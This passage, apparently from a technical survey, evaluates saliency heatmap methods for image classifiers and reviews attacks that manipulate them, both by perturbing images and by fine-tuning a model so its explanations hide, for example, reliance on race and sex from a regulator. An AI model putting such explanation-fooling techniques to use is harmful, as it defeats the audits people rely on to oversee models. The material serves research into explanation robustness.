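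$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big(S_c\big(x^{(0)}\big)-S_c\big(x^{(k)}\big)\Big)$$

where $L$ is the number of removals. Researchers then average this over many pictures. A high value means that the score fell early, so the map ranked influential pixels first. Some papers use the softmax probability instead of the score.

The four-pixel picture (2, 1, 1, 0), scored with the weights (1, 4, 0, −1), has a score of 6. SimpleGrad ranks pixel 2 first, then pixels 1, 3 and 4. Removing the pixels in that order by painting them black lowers the score to 2 and then to 0, where it stays. The drops from the original score are 0, 4, 6, 6 and 6, and their average, the AOPC, is 4.4. The table also gives the results for painting pixels grey (brightness 1), and it gives both possible values where a map has ties.

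| Map | AOPC with black | AOPC with grey |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleGrad | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| LRP, basic rule | 4.4 | 0.8 or 1.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3.2 or 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Random order, on average | 3.0 | 1.0 |

When the removed pixels are painted black, SimpleGrad and LRP do best. When they are painted grey, SimpleGrad does worse than a random order, because pixel 2 already has a brightness of 1 and painting it grey changes nothing. No replacement is neutral, so the AOPC depends on which one is used.

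Removing parts of a photograph also makes it unnatural. A dog with black squares over its face is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because of the squares themselves and not because the network relied on the face. Binder and colleagues reduce this problem by replacing each patch with the same patch from a blurred copy, which keeps the colours and removes the texture. They tested three networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, replacing the 30 patches with the highest average heatmap values. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

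This ranking is almost the reverse of the one from the weight test. Both results can be correct, because the tests measure different things. Zheng and colleagues point out that negative filtering highlights the pixels that activate many neurons, so removing them disrupts the decision. In a photograph of one object, a map that marks the object regardless of the class will score well. A high AOPC shows that the marked pixels matter to the model, but not that they matter specifically to the class being explained.

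Another way to handle unnatural images is to train a new network on masked pictures, as Shah and colleagues did. One version removes the pixels that the heatmap ranks as most important, and a larger fall in accuracy indicates a better heatmap. Sixt and colleagues report that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse than a random ranking in this version, so the test did not distinguish a method that follows the gradient from one that ignores the later layers.

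### Tasks with a known answer

Arras and colleagues wanted a test that leaves the picture and the model unchanged. Their data set, CLEVR-XAI, contains 10,000 pictures, each showing three to ten simple solids on a plain grey surface. The network receives a picture and a question, such as what colour a particular object is, and chooses from 28 answers. For 39,761 simple questions, a single object determines the answer. Another 100,000 questions involve comparisons, counting or spatial relations, so several objects may matter. Because software generated the scenes, the exact outline of every relevant object is available.

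Each question is about a particular object, so a method that marks every object in the picture does badly. This makes the test harder than one that uses ordinary photographs, where the object is usually large and central. Arras and colleagues note that on such photographs, even a baseline that always points to the centre does well when the test is whether the highest-valued pixel lies on the object.

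Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the heatmap's total relevance that falls on the relevant objects. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-ranked pixels that lie on those objects, where K is the number of pixels the objects contain. If an object covers 100 pixels and 80 of the 100 highest-ranked pixels lie on it, the rank accuracy is 0.8. Neither measure requires the heatmap to cover the whole object, because a network may recognise a cube from two of its corners.

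A comparison of ten methods on a Relation Network, which does very well on this task, produced some findings that contradict earlier comparisons. However, the objects a heatmap is expected to highlight are chosen from the task, not from how the network computes its answer. To name the colour of the only sphere, a network must establish that the other objects aren't spheres, so a faithful map might give them some relevance.

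Chest X-rays provide a more practical test, since radiologists can outline the abnormality. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven heatmap methods with human experts. According to Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, the test covered ten common pathologies, and all seven methods consistently did worse than radiologists. Saporta and colleagues found that the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes, and that Grad-CAM located abnormalities better when the model was more confident.

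One would expect a coarse grid to give low localisation scores for small abnormalities. With a 7 by 7 grid over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each position corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels. A common measure of localisation divides the area that two outlines share by the total area they cover. If an abnormality measures 16 by 16 pixels and the highlight fills the one grid position around it, the score is only 0.25, even though the highlight is in the right place.

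As with the bounding-box tests of LRP, the model can also cause a poor result, for example if the classifier recognises pneumonia from a marker at the edge of the film. The test measures the model and the heatmap method together. This may be the right measure for a doctor who wants to know where the disease is, but it can't show whether the map is faithful.

*Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* measures how much LRP maps overlap with hand-drawn outlines of the lungs, a looser target than the infection itself. This test can reveal that a classifier relies on the image border, but a map that marks the wrong part of the lung may score the same as one that marks the infection.

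### Recent evaluations

Researchers still use the weight test on new model designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a transformer called HiT and finds that the maps change greatly when the weights are randomized. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. By Binder and colleagues' argument, this conclusion is too strong, because the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

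No ranking of the three methods is consistent across tests. Gradients do well in tests that randomise the weights and badly in tests that remove pixels, while several forms of LRP do the opposite. Sarpong and Commey report in their 2026 survey that evaluations on the same benchmarks reach incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. A better benchmark could therefore reveal more bad maps, but it couldn't identify one method that is best for every purpose.

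## Changing the heatmap by changing the image

A heatmap method can pass every test in the previous section and still give very different maps for two pictures that look the same. Researchers produce such pairs deliberately. They take a picture and search for a small change that alters the heatmap while the classifier's prediction stays as it was. Ghorbani and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem:

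$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{label}(x+\delta)=\mathrm{label}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $\delta$ is the change to it, $I(x)$ is the heatmap for $x$, and $D$ measures how much two heatmaps differ. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value, so under the first condition no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The second condition keeps the label the same.

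This form of the problem is untargeted because any different map will do, and the change can make the heatmap useless. In the targeted form, which Dombrowski and colleagues study, someone first picks a target map and then searches for a change to the image that makes the method produce it. This can make the heatmap highlight a region they chose.

A score with two pixels shows how the map can change while the score doesn't:

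$$S(x)=x_1+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-0.5)$$

For the picture (1, 0.49), the ReLU is off, the score is 1 and the SimpleGrad map is (1, 0). For (0.98, 0.51), the ReLU is on and the score is still 0.98 + 0.02 = 1, but the map is (1, 2). Each pixel changed by only 0.02, yet pixel 2 went from no importance to the most. A deep network has many ReLUs, so a search can find many ways to alter the map.

### Untargeted changes

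Ghorbani and colleagues tested 512 ImageNet pictures that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. They used SimpleGrad with absolute values, integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that divides up the difference between a picture's score and that of a reference picture. They rescaled every map so that its values added up to one, and tried three attacks:

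- The top-k attack lowers the total importance of the k pixels that ranked highest in the original map.
- The centre-of-mass attack moves the map's centre as far as possible. The centre is the average pixel position, weighted by importance.
- The targeted-region attack raises the total importance inside a region chosen in advance. It controls where the importance goes but not the exact map.

Each attack took 300 small steps and clipped any pixel that went past the limit. From the images produced along the way that still had the original label, the researchers kept the one that changed the heatmap most. As a baseline, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel by $\varepsilon$.

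Even random changes with $\varepsilon=8$, presumably on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, left on average less than 30 percent of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. The top-k and centre-of-mass attacks reduced both this overlap and the rank correlation much further. Ghorbani and colleagues show those averages only in graphs. The classifier's confidence didn't change significantly.

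The 30 percent figure overstates the visible effect of random noise because top-k overlap is too sensitive to small shifts. Ghorbani and colleagues observed that noise left the overall shape of the maps mostly intact. They found that movement of the map's centre of mass matched the visible change best. The centre-of-mass attack was the strongest by that measure, as expected, since it was designed to maximise it.

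Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate, probably because it averages the gradient over many images between the reference and the original. Heatmaps were also harder to alter for the small CIFAR-10 images than for ImageNet images.

The evidence for the targeted-region attack is a set of individual examples, because each picture needs its own region. In one, SqueezeNet correctly labelled a picture "trailer truck" before and after the change, but the heatmaps from all three methods moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

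In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues add a trial with deep Taylor decomposition on 100 ImageNet pictures to show that the attacks also work on methods that don't use the gradient directly. They again report the results as a graph, this time of how far the map's centre moved. Integrated gradients remained the most robust of the four methods. Deep Taylor decomposition gives the same maps as LRP's z-plus rule under the conditions described earlier, so the trial is some evidence about LRP, but it is weak because it used a small sample and a single measure.

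Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, object that in this kind of experiment the altered image may contain stronger features for the same label in a new place, in which case the heatmap should move. Keeping the label the same doesn't rule this out, since the class score could rise a good deal without changing which class comes first. A stricter experiment would keep the scores almost constant.

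### Reproducing a chosen map

Dombrowski and colleagues impose roughly that condition. For a target map $h^t$, they look for an altered picture $x'$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\|h(x')-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x')-g(x)\|^2$$

where $h(x')$ is the heatmap of the altered picture and $g$ the network's vector of outputs for all classes. The first term is small when the heatmap resembles the target. The second is small when the outputs stay close to the original ones, and the positive number $\gamma$ sets how much this counts. The formula has no term for the size of the change to the picture. Dombrowski and colleagues checked that afterwards, by comparing the two pictures numerically and by eye.

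They used a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and ran the attack on 100 pictures for each of six methods, including SimpleGrad, integrated gradients and LRP. For each run, they drew two pictures at random and altered one until its heatmap resembled the other's. In their main example, a photograph of a dog gets the heatmap of a photograph of a cat.

The predicted class never changed. The median distance between the original and altered output vectors was on the order of 0.001 for every method, so the probabilities of the other classes barely changed either. This answers much of Subramanya and colleagues' objection, because stronger evidence in a new place would normally raise the class score unless weaker evidence elsewhere offset it.

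For both SimpleGrad and LRP, the manipulated maps closely resembled their targets by SSIM, Pearson correlation and mean squared error. Dombrowski and colleagues show the distributions as box plots and don't give exact values in the text. Because they rescaled each map to sum to one over some 50,000 pixels, the mean squared error between two maps can't exceed about 0.00004, even if the maps have nothing in common. It therefore adds little to the SSIM and the Pearson correlation.

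Most of the targets were heatmaps of real photographs, which have the texture that the heatmap method normally produces. The paper also includes a heatmap altered to spell out that it had been manipulated, so the attack can reproduce at least some targets that look nothing like an ordinary heatmap. The attack also worked with SimpleGrad on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, and with LRP on CIFAR-10 pictures.

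The LRP result concerns the z-plus rule. Its maps hardly depend on the class and change smoothly when a digit moves across an image, but the attack still altered them. The maps depend on the activations the image produces, and the attack searches for the image change that shifts those activations in the way that best alters the map. Simply moving a digit is unlikely to do this. Conservation doesn't prevent the attack either, because it fixes only the total relevance.

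### Why the search needs a substitute for ReLU

Improving the altered image step by step requires calculating how the heatmap changes when each pixel changes. A SimpleGrad map consists of first derivatives of the score, so this calculation uses second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. In the two-pixel example, the map stays at (1, 0) as pixel 2 rises from 0.40 to 0.49, and nothing indicates that it will jump to (1, 2) just past 0.5.

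During the search, both groups therefore replace the ReLU with the softplus function, which has the same general shape but bends gradually:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how sharply the function bends, and for a very large $\beta$ the function is almost a ReLU. Its slope is $1/(1+e^{-\beta z})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The table shows the SimpleGrad maps of the two example pictures. The two pictures have exactly equal scores with any of these functions.

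| Function | Map for (1, 0.49) | Map for (0.98, 0.51) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (1, 0.54) | (1, 1.46) |
| Softplus, β = 10 | (1, 0.95) | (1, 1.05) |

With softplus, the map starts to change before pixel 2 reaches 0.5, so the search has a direction to follow. Both groups used softplus only for the search. They then computed the heatmap of the altered picture with the original ReLU network, and the manipulation still worked.

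A small $\beta$ makes the search easier but makes the softplus network's maps less like the real network's. Dombrowski and colleagues got slightly better results by starting with a small $\beta$ and increasing it during the search. This didn't improve the results for LRP, which they attribute to the LRP rules not depending explicitly on the ReLU's second derivative. Relevance under z-plus depends on the activations, which already change gradually with the pixels.

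### Curvature of the surface of equal score

The table also suggests why small changes are enough. The more sharply the function bends, the more the map differs between two neighbouring pictures. Dombrowski and colleagues turn this into a theorem about the surface of equal score, the set of all pictures with the same class score.

The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, because moving along the surface leaves the score unchanged. The more sharply the surface bends, the more the gradient's direction differs between neighbouring pictures.

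A circle's curvature is one divided by its radius, which is the angle, in radians, that the perpendicular turns per unit of distance along the circle. Moving 0.1 along a circle of radius 10 turns the perpendicular by 0.01 radians, or about half a degree. On a circle of radius 0.1, the same movement turns it by one radian, or about 57 degrees. In the two-pixel example, the surface of equal score is two straight lines that meet in a corner at (1, 0.5), where the curvature is infinite and the gradient changes direction abruptly.

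The theorem covers networks with softplus functions and gives the bound

$$\|n(p)-n(p_0)\|\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\;d_g(p,p_0)\;\le\;\beta\,C\,d_g(p,p_0)$$

Its terms are as follows:

- $p$ and $p_0$ are two pictures with the same class score, and $p_0$ lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $p$.
- $n=\nabla S_c/\|\nabla S_c\|$ is the SimpleGrad map divided by its own length, which leaves only its direction. The left side of the bound is the difference between the two pictures' maps.
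- $\lambda_{\max}$ measures the sharpest bend. A surface with many dimensions can bend by different amounts in different directions, and its principal curvatures describe these bends. $\lambda_{\max}$ is the one with the largest absolute value anywhere on the part of the surface within $\varepsilon$ of $p$.
- $d_g(p,p_0)$, the geodesic distance, is the length of the shortest path from $p$ to $p_0$ that stays on this part of the surface.
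- $\beta$ is the sharpness of the softplus function.
- $C$ is a positive constant that depends on the network's weights. It grows with the size of the weights in each layer, and it is larger if the gradient is very short somewhere near $p$.

The theorem assumes that the part of the surface near $p$ is in one piece and that the gradient's length there never falls below some fixed positive value.

The first inequality comes from adding up how much the perpendicular turns along the path. The second comes from a limit on the curvature. Apart from its sign, the curvature in a given direction is the score's second derivative along the surface divided by the length of the gradient. The second derivatives of a softplus network can't exceed $\beta$ times a number computed from the weights, so the curvature has a similar limit.

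A path along a curved surface can be much longer than the straight line between its ends. So two pictures that are almost identical pixel by pixel can be far apart along the surface, and the bound then allows their maps to differ greatly. The bound also shrinks as $\beta$ decreases, and a defence discussed later uses this.

The theorem gives only an upper limit on how far the map can turn. A high limit doesn't prove that the map turns that far or that anyone can make it match a chosen target; the evidence for that comes from the experiments. For the original ReLU network the limit is infinite, because $\beta$ would have to be infinite. The proof also assumes a chain of weighted sums and softplus functions, so it doesn't cover VGG-16's max-pooling layers, which add more corners to the surface. Dombrowski and colleagues don't calculate $C$ for a trained network. Ghorbani and colleagues derive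 a related limit from the product of the layers' weight sizes and caution that such limits are rarely tight in practice.

The theorem covers only the direction of the SimpleGrad map. Dombrowski and colleagues expect a similar result for LRP, because their attack worked on it too, but they leave the proof to future work. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM either, since Grad-CAM combines gradients with feature maps.

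### The number of pixels

Ghorbani and colleagues give a second reason why small changes are enough, which is that a picture has so many pixels. To a first approximation, a small change $\delta$ to the picture changes the gradient by $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. They apply this to a score that is a curved function $g$ of one weighted sum, $S=g(w^Tx)$. If every pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight, each derivative changes, relative to its original value, by

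$$\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1\,\frac{g''(w^Tx)}{g'(w^Tx)}$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose all weights have the same size and the vector $w$ has length 1. The sum is then the square root of the number of pixel values, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. This fits their finding that maps for ImageNet pictures were easier to alter.

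The formula explains less than it seems to. In this model every derivative changes by the same factor, so rescaling the map to sum to one, as in the paper's experiments, removes the effect. The alteration also changes the score more than any other, so an attack that preserves the prediction can't use it.

For this reason Ghorbani and colleagues also analyse a network with several hidden neurons whose weight vectors are perpendicular. The alteration that changes the gradient most follows the weights of a single neuron, while the one that changes the score most combines the weights of all the neurons. They then measure the angle between these two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They conclude that the directions can be perpendicular, which makes it possible to change the map without changing the prediction.

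### The evidence for Grad-CAM

Neither Ghorbani and colleagues nor Dombrowski and colleagues tested Grad-CAM, in the main text or the appendices, although Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey lists it among the methods they manipulated. Dombrowski and colleagues only cite it. The "airliner" picture that Selvaraju and colleagues present as a sign of robustness doesn't test whether the heatmap can be manipulated either, because they made the picture to change the prediction and didn't try to change the heatmap.

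In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) alter a picture so that the classifier assigns it to a wrong class they chose and the heatmap matches a map they chose. They change each pixel by at most about 3 percent of the brightness range. For Grad-CAM, they used the original picture's map as the target. The new map differed from the original by an average of 0.07 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 for an ordinary attack that ignores the map. The classifier assigned every altered picture to the chosen wrong class.

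So a small change to the picture can control Grad-CAM's map and the prediction separately. But this attack changed the prediction and kept the map, which is the reverse of the problem in this section. Zhang et al. and Subramanya et al. both found that a heatmap can fail to reveal that a picture was altered to change its label.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues is closer, although it used class activation mapping (CAM). Each target map was a rectangle or circle of ones, placed at random on a background of zeros and so unrelated to the picture. On a ResNet-50, the CAM maps of the altered pictures differed from these targets by 0.04 on average and from the original maps by 0.50. Grad-CAM on this network gives the CAM map without its negative values, so the result should largely carry over. Here too, however, the attack changed the predicted class.

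The same attack was less precise for gradient maps. The altered maps differed from the targets by 0.10 and from the original maps by 0.16. A solid block is an unusual shape for a gradient map, so this result doesn't contradict Dombrowski and colleagues, who mostly used real gradient maps as targets.

Grad-CAM is vulnerable to this kind of attack for a different reason from SimpleGrad. Its weights come from gradients, and Zhang and colleagues point out that in a ReLU network these weights stay constant under almost any tiny change to the image. But the feature maps change continuously with the pixels, so the search can use them to alter the heatmap and doesn't need a smooth substitute for the ReLU.

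An attack can move the brightest spot in the heatmap without changing the class score. In a network with global average pooling, such as ResNet-50, the score is the average of the CAM values plus a bias. If two positions have the values 8 and 4, swapping them moves the brightest spot but leaves their average at 6, so the score stays the same. To keep the other classes' scores constant as well, the attack would also have to preserve the average of each of those classes' CAM values.

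An attack that can choose both the class and the map should also be able to choose the class the picture already has. An attacker can therefore probably change a Grad-CAM map without changing the prediction, at least in networks like ResNet-50. This is an inference from the CAM results, and none of these experiments measured it. The inference is weaker for VGG, because Grad-CAM's weights can jump there when ReLUs in the fully connected layers switch on or off.

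The SimpleGrad results can't fill the gap, because an alteration made for one method often has no useful effect on another. When Zhang and colleagues altered pictures to change the predicted class but preserve the gradient map, the CAM maps differed from the originals by 0.24, about the same as after an ordinary attack (0.22). Piland and colleagues manipulate Grad-CAM without affecting the classifier's performance, but they do it by training the model, not by altering the pictures.

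## Changing the heatmap by retraining the model

Someone who controls the model can change its weights to alter the heatmaps of all pictures at once, including pictures not used in the training. Changing heatmaps by altering the pictures requires a separate search for each one. Heo and colleagues changed Grad-CAM and LRP heatmaps by fine-tuning (continuing to train) networks that were already trained on ImageNet. Their training objective rewarded both correct labels and misleading heatmaps.

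Heo and colleagues' motivating example uses personal data instead of pictures. They trained a classifier with eight convolutional layers on "Adult income", a data set for predicting people's income, and LRP gave high relevance to race and sex. They then fine-tuned the classifier to give these two features no relevance. Its accuracy stayed essentially the same, but the LRP result no longer revealed the bias. A developer could submit such a model to a regulator instead of fixing it, and a regulator who looked only at the LRP result would miss the bias. If the regulator can run the model, though, they could change an applicant's recorded sex and see whether the prediction changes. Heo and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the regulator could not detect the bias without the original model or the training data.

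### The training objective

If $w_0$ stands for the original weights and $w$ for the weights during fine-tuning, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\mathcal{L}_C(w)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_F(w,w_0)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which is small when the network gives the correct labels a high probability. The second is a penalty that shrinks as the heatmaps approach the intended result. $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, and Heo and colleagues used values from 0.25 to 15.

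To reduce the penalty, training needs the derivative of the heatmap with respect to each weight. The researchers treat calculating the heatmap as part of the forward pass, so backpropagation can run from both terms back through the heatmap to the weights. Unlike the search for an altered picture, this doesn't require a smooth substitute for the ReLU, because a ReLU network's gradient depends directly on the weights, even though it changes only in jumps as the pixels vary. For the score $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and the pixels (0.51, 0.50), the SimpleGrad map is (3, −3). Raising the weight from 3 to 3.1 changes the map to (3.1, −3.1).

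Passive fooling makes the heatmaps uninformative. It has three versions, each with its own penalty. Here $h_y(w)$ is the heatmap for the picture's correct class $y$, and $d$ is the number of values in it:

- Location fooling makes the heatmap highlight a fixed region whatever the picture shows. The penalty is $\frac{1}{d}\|h_y(w)-m\|^2$, where the mask $m$ is 1 in the chosen region and 0 elsewhere. The region in the main experiments is a frame around the picture, one seventh of the picture's width on each side.
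- Top-k fooling lowers the values of the pixels that originally ranked in the top k percent. The penalty is the sum of $|h_{y,j}(w)|$ over those pixels, and it doesn't specify where the importance should go.
- Center-mass fooling moves the heatmap's centre of mass as far as possible from where it was. The penalty is $-\|C(h_y(w))-C(h_y(w_0))\|_1$, where $C$ is the centre. The minus sign makes the penalty fall as the distance grows.

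Active fooling makes the heatmap point at a different object. Heo and colleagues chose two classes, "African elephant" ($c_1$) and "fire engine" ($c_2$), and trained the network to swap their heatmaps:

$$\mathcal{L}_F=\frac{1}{2d}\Big(\|h_{c_1}(w)-h_{c_2}(w_0)\|^2+\|h_{c_2}(w)-h_{c_1}(w_0)\|^2\Big)$$

averaged over the training pictures. The first term is small when the new elephant map matches the original fire-engine map, and the second is small when the reverse holds.

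### Pictures and layers

The experiments used pre-trained VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 models. For Passive fooling, both the classification loss and the penalty used the ImageNet training set. The researchers then computed heatmaps for 10,000 randomly selected validation images.

Active fooling needs pictures that contain both objects, so the researchers made 1,300 composites, each a two-by-two grid of two elephant pictures and two fire-engine pictures. They varied the arrangement so that the network couldn't memorise where each object was. They computed the penalty on 1,100 composites and the classification loss on ordinary ImageNet pictures, then tested on the remaining 200 composites.

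Heo and colleagues mostly computed their composite LRP maps by stopping the backward pass at a late layer, which was the last convolutional layer in VGG19 and the last block in the other two networks. They found these maps easier to manipulate than LRP maps computed at the pixels.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Heo and colleagues' paper asked what results at a late layer show about ordinary, pixel-level LRP. LRP passes relevance from the late layer down to the pixels, so a change at that layer should carry over. In the published examples of Location fooling, the object does have low or negative relevance in the pixel-level maps. However, the paper gives pixel-level success rates only for Active fooling. On VGG19 these were almost the same as at the late layer, but on ResNet50 they were 10.7 and 24.3 percent for the two classes, compared with 34.0 and 31.5 percent at the late layer. The late-layer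 rates may therefore overstate how well the manipulation works on the maps people usually see.

SimpleGrad's maps at the late layer were too noisy to use as a target, so the study's main tables include SimpleGrad only to test whether manipulating another method also affects it. The only direct attempt to manipulate SimpleGrad was a trial against SmoothGrad, which is discussed with the defences. The abstract's claim that all three methods "can be easily fooled" is therefore better supported for Grad-CAM and LRP than for SimpleGrad.

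### When a heatmap counts as fooled

The fooling success rate (FSR) is the share of test pictures for which a test value $t_i$ falls within a preset range $R$:

$$\mathrm{FSR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{t_i\in R\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each type of fooling has its own test value and range.

| Fooling | Test value | Range for success |
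|---|---|---|
| Location | Mean squared difference between the heatmap and the frame | 0 to 0.2 |
| Top-k | Total absolute value left on the pixels that originally ranked highest | 0 to 0.3 |
| Center-mass | Distance that the centre moved, divided by the picture's diagonal | 0.1 to 1 |
| Active | Rank correlation with the other class's original map, minus that with the class's own original map | 0.5 to 2 |

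Heo and colleagues set these ranges by eye. They looked at heatmaps and their test values from successive stages of fine-tuning, and chose the value at which the manipulation seemed to have succeeded.

The success range for Location fooling excludes blank and uniform maps, but it includes some maps whose brightest spot is still in the middle of the picture. On a 7 by 7 grid, the frame covers 24 of the 49 positions. A blank map has a test value of 24/49, or about 0.49, and a uniform map can't get below about 0.25, so neither counts as a success. A map with a value of 0.4 everywhere in the frame, 1 at one central position and 0 elsewhere does count, because its test value is (24 × 0.36 + 1)/49, or about 0.197.

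The Center-mass criterion is similarly lenient. A tenth of the diagonal of a 224 by 224 pixel image is about 32 pixels, so the centre of the map could move that far and still lie on a large object.

The Active criterion can be too strict. If a manipulation swaps the two maps perfectly, the new elephant map has a correlation of 1 with the original fire-engine map. Its correlation with the original elephant map equals the correlation between the two original maps. If that was 0.6, the test value is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the perfect swap counts as a failure.

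The reviewer who asked about late-layer LRP also called FSR indirect and would have preferred to measure how much each heatmap changed, for example with a rank correlation. That would make the results easier to compare with other studies, but a low correlation wouldn't show that a heatmap had moved to the frame, so it would have been useful to report both measures.

Another problem with FSR, which Fang and Choromanska (2020) point out in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, is that its thresholds are the same for every network and heatmap method. Some methods produce more diffuse maps than others, so the same threshold may be easy to reach with one method and hard with another. When they used FSR, they set separate thresholds for each combination of network and method.

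### Success rates for Passive fooling

The table gives the FSR, in percent, for the method that each manipulation targeted. LRP here means LRP at the late layer.

| Fooling and target | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
| Location, LRP | 87.5 | 83.2 | 26.6 |
| Top-k, Grad-CAM | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Top-k, LRP | 96.3 | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| Center-mass, Grad-CAM | 81.0 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
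| Center-mass, LRP | 99.9 | 63.3 | 51.9 |

Only the rate for Location fooling of LRP on DenseNet121 is below 50 percent. The fine-tuning did not use the validation pictures, so the networks didn't just memorise altered heatmaps for particular pictures.

Grad-CAM has the higher rate in every comparison on ResNet50 and DenseNet121, while the results on VGG19 are mixed. This might mean that Grad-CAM is easier to manipulate, but the shared thresholds make it hard to be sure. Grad-CAM could be manipulated even though it had passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests.

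Another reviewer of Heo and colleagues' paper asked why anyone would use Passive fooling, since the resulting maps might look suspicious. This is a good objection to Location fooling, because a user who saw several heatmaps with a bright frame would probably realise that something was wrong. Top-k and Center-mass fooling don't prescribe a fixed pattern, so they may be harder to notice. All three could still be useful to someone who only wants to hide what the model relies on.

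### Swapping the elephant and the fire engine

Active fooling worked much less consistently. Each cell gives the FSR for the elephant map and then the fire-engine map, again in percent and for the method the manipulation targeted.

| Target | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.0 / 70.0 | 76.0 / 87.5 | 4.0 / 0.0 |
| LRP | 94.5 / 95.0 | 34.0 / 31.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Heo and colleagues write that the maps were clearly swapped in VGG19 and nearly swapped in ResNet50. For VGG19, this is true of LRP, but with Grad-CAM as the target, the fire-engine map met the criterion in 140 of the 200 composites and the elephant map in only two.

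On DenseNet121, the only successes were eight elephant maps with Grad-CAM as the target. The researchers gave the penalty a weight of 15 for this network, compared with 2 for the others, so a low weight doesn't explain the failures. They suspect their threshold was too conservative, because some of the DenseNet121 maps appeared to shift towards the other object. If the network's original maps for the two classes were fairly similar, even a perfect swap would have counted as a failure, as in the calculation above. The paper doesn't give the correlations between the original maps, which would show whether this was the case.

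The same problem could have lowered the LRP rates on ResNet50. Sixt and colleagues found that composite LRP maps on this network hardly depend on the class. By their explanation, the maps depend less on the class as relevance passes down through more layers, which would fit the even lower rates at the pixel level.

The first reviewer doubted that composites and a single pair of classes could support a general claim about two objects in the same picture. Heo and colleagues do show one real photograph, of a circus elephant pulling a fire engine, which VGG19 labelled "Indian elephant". After Active fooling, the heatmaps highlighted the fire engine, so the effect can carry over to an ordinary photograph and a related class, but one example doesn't show how often it does. The paper includes no tests of other pairs of classes.

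### The cost in accuracy

Heo and colleagues report that the manipulation lowered accuracy by around 2 percentage points for the top prediction (top-1) and 1 point for the top five (top-5). Their table covers 24 manipulated models, tested on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The next table shows the smallest and largest drops in accuracy for each network.

| | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
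|---|---|---|---|
| Original top-1 accuracy (%) | 72.4 | 76.1 | 74.4 |
| Smallest top-1 loss (points) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Largest top-1 loss (points) | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Largest top-5 loss (points) | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The average top-1 loss is 1.6 points, so "around 2" fairly describes the typical case, but six of the 24 models lost more than 2 points. The largest loss, from 76.1 to 73.0 percent, came from Location fooling of LRP on ResNet50, where at least about 1,550 pictures went from a correct label to a wrong one.

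A buyer who knew the original model's published accuracy might notice a loss of this size, but a buyer of a custom model would have nothing to compare it with.

Individual predictions can also change without affecting overall accuracy. If a manipulated model corrects 500 of the original's mistakes and makes 500 new ones, its accuracy is the same despite 1,000 changed predictions. The classification loss compares predictions with the correct labels, so it doesn't directly penalise such changes. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) uses a similar fine-tuning method but compares the new model's outputs with the original model's, which is a better way to keep individual predictions the same.

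Heo and colleagues also checked whether Active fooling reduced accuracy mainly in the two classes they had swapped. They conclude that it didn't, and most of their figures support this. However, in the VGG19 model manipulated with LRP, which had the most successful swap in the study, accuracy on fire engines fell from 94 to 78 percent. Each class has only 50 validation pictures, so the number correct fell from 47 to 39. Some of the drop may be chance, but a successful swap may also make the network worse at recognising the swapped objects.

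### Effects on the methods that weren't targeted

A manipulation aimed at one heatmap method sometimes altered the others as well. For Location fooling, the rates in percent were:

| Targeted method | Method tested | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | Grad-CAM | 0.8 | 42.1 | 35.7 |
| LRP | SimpleGrad | 66.8 | 81.1 | 88.2 |
| Grad-CAM | LRP | 5.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Grad-CAM | SimpleGrad | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.1 |

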